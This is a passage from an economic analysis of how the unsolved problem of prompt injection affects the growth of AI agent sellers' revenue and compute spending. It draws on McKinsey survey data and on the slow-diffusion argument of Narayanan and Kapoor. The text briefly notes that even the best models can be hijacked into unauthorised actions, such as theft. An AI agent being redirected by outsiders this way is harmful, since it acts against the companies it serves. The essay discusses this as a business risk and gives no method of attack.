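Suppose revenue starts at 100 and triples every year, reaching 2,700 after three years. The cautious one-off gain would raise that to about 2,830, and the optimistic one to about 3,470. If a defence instead raised the yearly growth factor from 3 to 3.3, revenue would reach about 3,590. This modest change in the growth rate would add more than the optimistic one-off gain from the third year on, by a widening margin.

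The record so far fits a limit on the level of revenue better than a limit on its growth, because sellers' revenue multiplied and large companies went on scaling agents while prompt injection remained unsolved. But the two kinds of limit could look the same while most of the growth came from coding, where companies tolerate the risk. Once most programmers use agents heavily, further growth will have to come from work such as customer service and accounts payable. If fear of outsiders keeps agents out of that work, a limit that used to delay sellers' revenue by a few weeks would begin to slow its growth. One sign would be growth slowing first in tasks that need all three conditions for theft, while internal research and reporting kept expanding. Sellers' published totals don't separate these two groups of tasks.

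The size of the gain matters for computing power because revenue helps to pay for it. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 while its revenue more than tripled, and Friar said that the two had moved closely together. Each probably increases the other, since more computing power lets a company serve more customers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. If all of Anthropic's revenue came from company agents, a one-off gain of 4.8 percent would bring in about $3.9 billion a year, and a gain of 28.7 percent about $23 billion, before the cost of running the extra agents.

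The smaller sum would hardly change what Anthropic could build. The larger one would help, but a seller growing at the recent pace would reach the same revenue three months later without the defence. Slower growth over several years would be much more serious, because many of these costs are fixed and some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned in the filing that slower growth than expected could strain its liquidity.

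### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. Factories that bought electric motors gained little until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in work where mistakes are dangerous.

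If they are right, u is small. Even with a perfect defence, the manufacturer could need years to merge its supplier lists, rewrite its payment rules and decide who answers for the agent's errors. Several of McKinsey's results fit this view, including the lack of growth among smaller companies and the unchanged share that see any profit. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey writes in the survey report that the limit on adoption is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". According to ITPro, Accenture, which like McKinsey sells help with such changes, also found that companies were changing their processes more slowly than they were installing AI.

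Anthropic's ninefold revenue growth in ten months is compatible with AI taking decades to spread widely, because a few customers can spend a great deal. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year. Use may be growing quickly among programmers while other work changes slowly. If so, revenue is a poor guide to how soon an accounts department will adopt AI.

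Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as one of several reasons for slow adoption in high-stakes work, so a credible defence would remove one of the limits. They would expect the others to delay most of the extra revenue.

### Security as a precondition for scale

Security vendors make the opposite argument, that companies can't use agents widely until they can control them. The head of one vendor told Business Standard that security will become "a prerequisite for scaling AI", and listed what companies will need first, including tightly controlled permissions, continuous testing and protection while agents run. His company sells security, but McKinsey's survey gives his claim some support. The 6 percent of respondents whose companies gain most from AI were 2.7 times as likely as others to be scaling non-coding agents. They were also much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended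 actions by AI.

Those companies may have scaled because they controlled the risks, or they may have had to control more risks because they had scaled. We can't tell from the survey which came first, and only 92 respondents belonged to this group. McKinsey also found that 40 percent of large companies are already scaling agents. Since even the best models can still be hijacked, this suggests that companies don't strictly need a solution to hijacking before they scale. Limited permissions seem to have given most of them enough security to begin.

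The same executive said he didn't believe the risks would slow investment in AI in the long term. Both statements can be true if companies buy protection as they expand, as thousands have done with Microsoft's E7 suite, and treat it as part of the price of an agent. Protection would then be a growing business of its own. But if companies will keep investing anyway, as he expects, the lack of a perfect defence is not slowing the growth of agent sellers much.
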